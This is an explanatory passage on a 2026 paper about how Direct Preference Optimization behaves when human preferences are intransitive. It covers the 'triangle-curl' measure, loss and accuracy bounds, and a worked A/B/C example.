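Luo and colleagues assume that a true reward function exists. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, ask what happens to DPO if it doesn't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of people choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero for any three answers. Suppose people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Both log-odds are about 1, so the model predicts that people pick A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and no set of scores reproduces their choices, although those choices still rank the answers consistently as A, B, C.

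Wills and colleagues average the square of this sum over random triples of answers and call the result the triangle-curl. They prove that DPO's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most the sum of three terms: one that shrinks as the network grows, one that depends on the amount of data, and 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If people's choices are never nearly certain and the scores are bounded, a non-zero triangle-curl also means that some excess loss remains however large the network is.

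The proof also gives a bound on accuracy, meaning how often training raises the odds of the answer people prefer, but the bound is loose. With a triangle-curl of 1, it allows accuracy to fall by up to 29 percentage points even with unlimited data and an unlimited network. In the example with A, B and C, the best-fitting scores would still put every pair in the right order, so no accuracy would be lost. Wills and colleagues add that this accuracy does not show that the generated answers are any better, since both answers in a pair can lose probability.

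The floor applies to any model that predicts choices from differences between scores, including a Bayesian one. As comparisons accumulate, a posterior over such scores would converge on the best-fitting set and concentrate there. Wills and colleagues suggest detecting the failure by estimating the triangle-curl from data, but they leave this to future work. It would require people to compare all three pairs among three answers, so a dataset with only two answers per prompt isn't enough.
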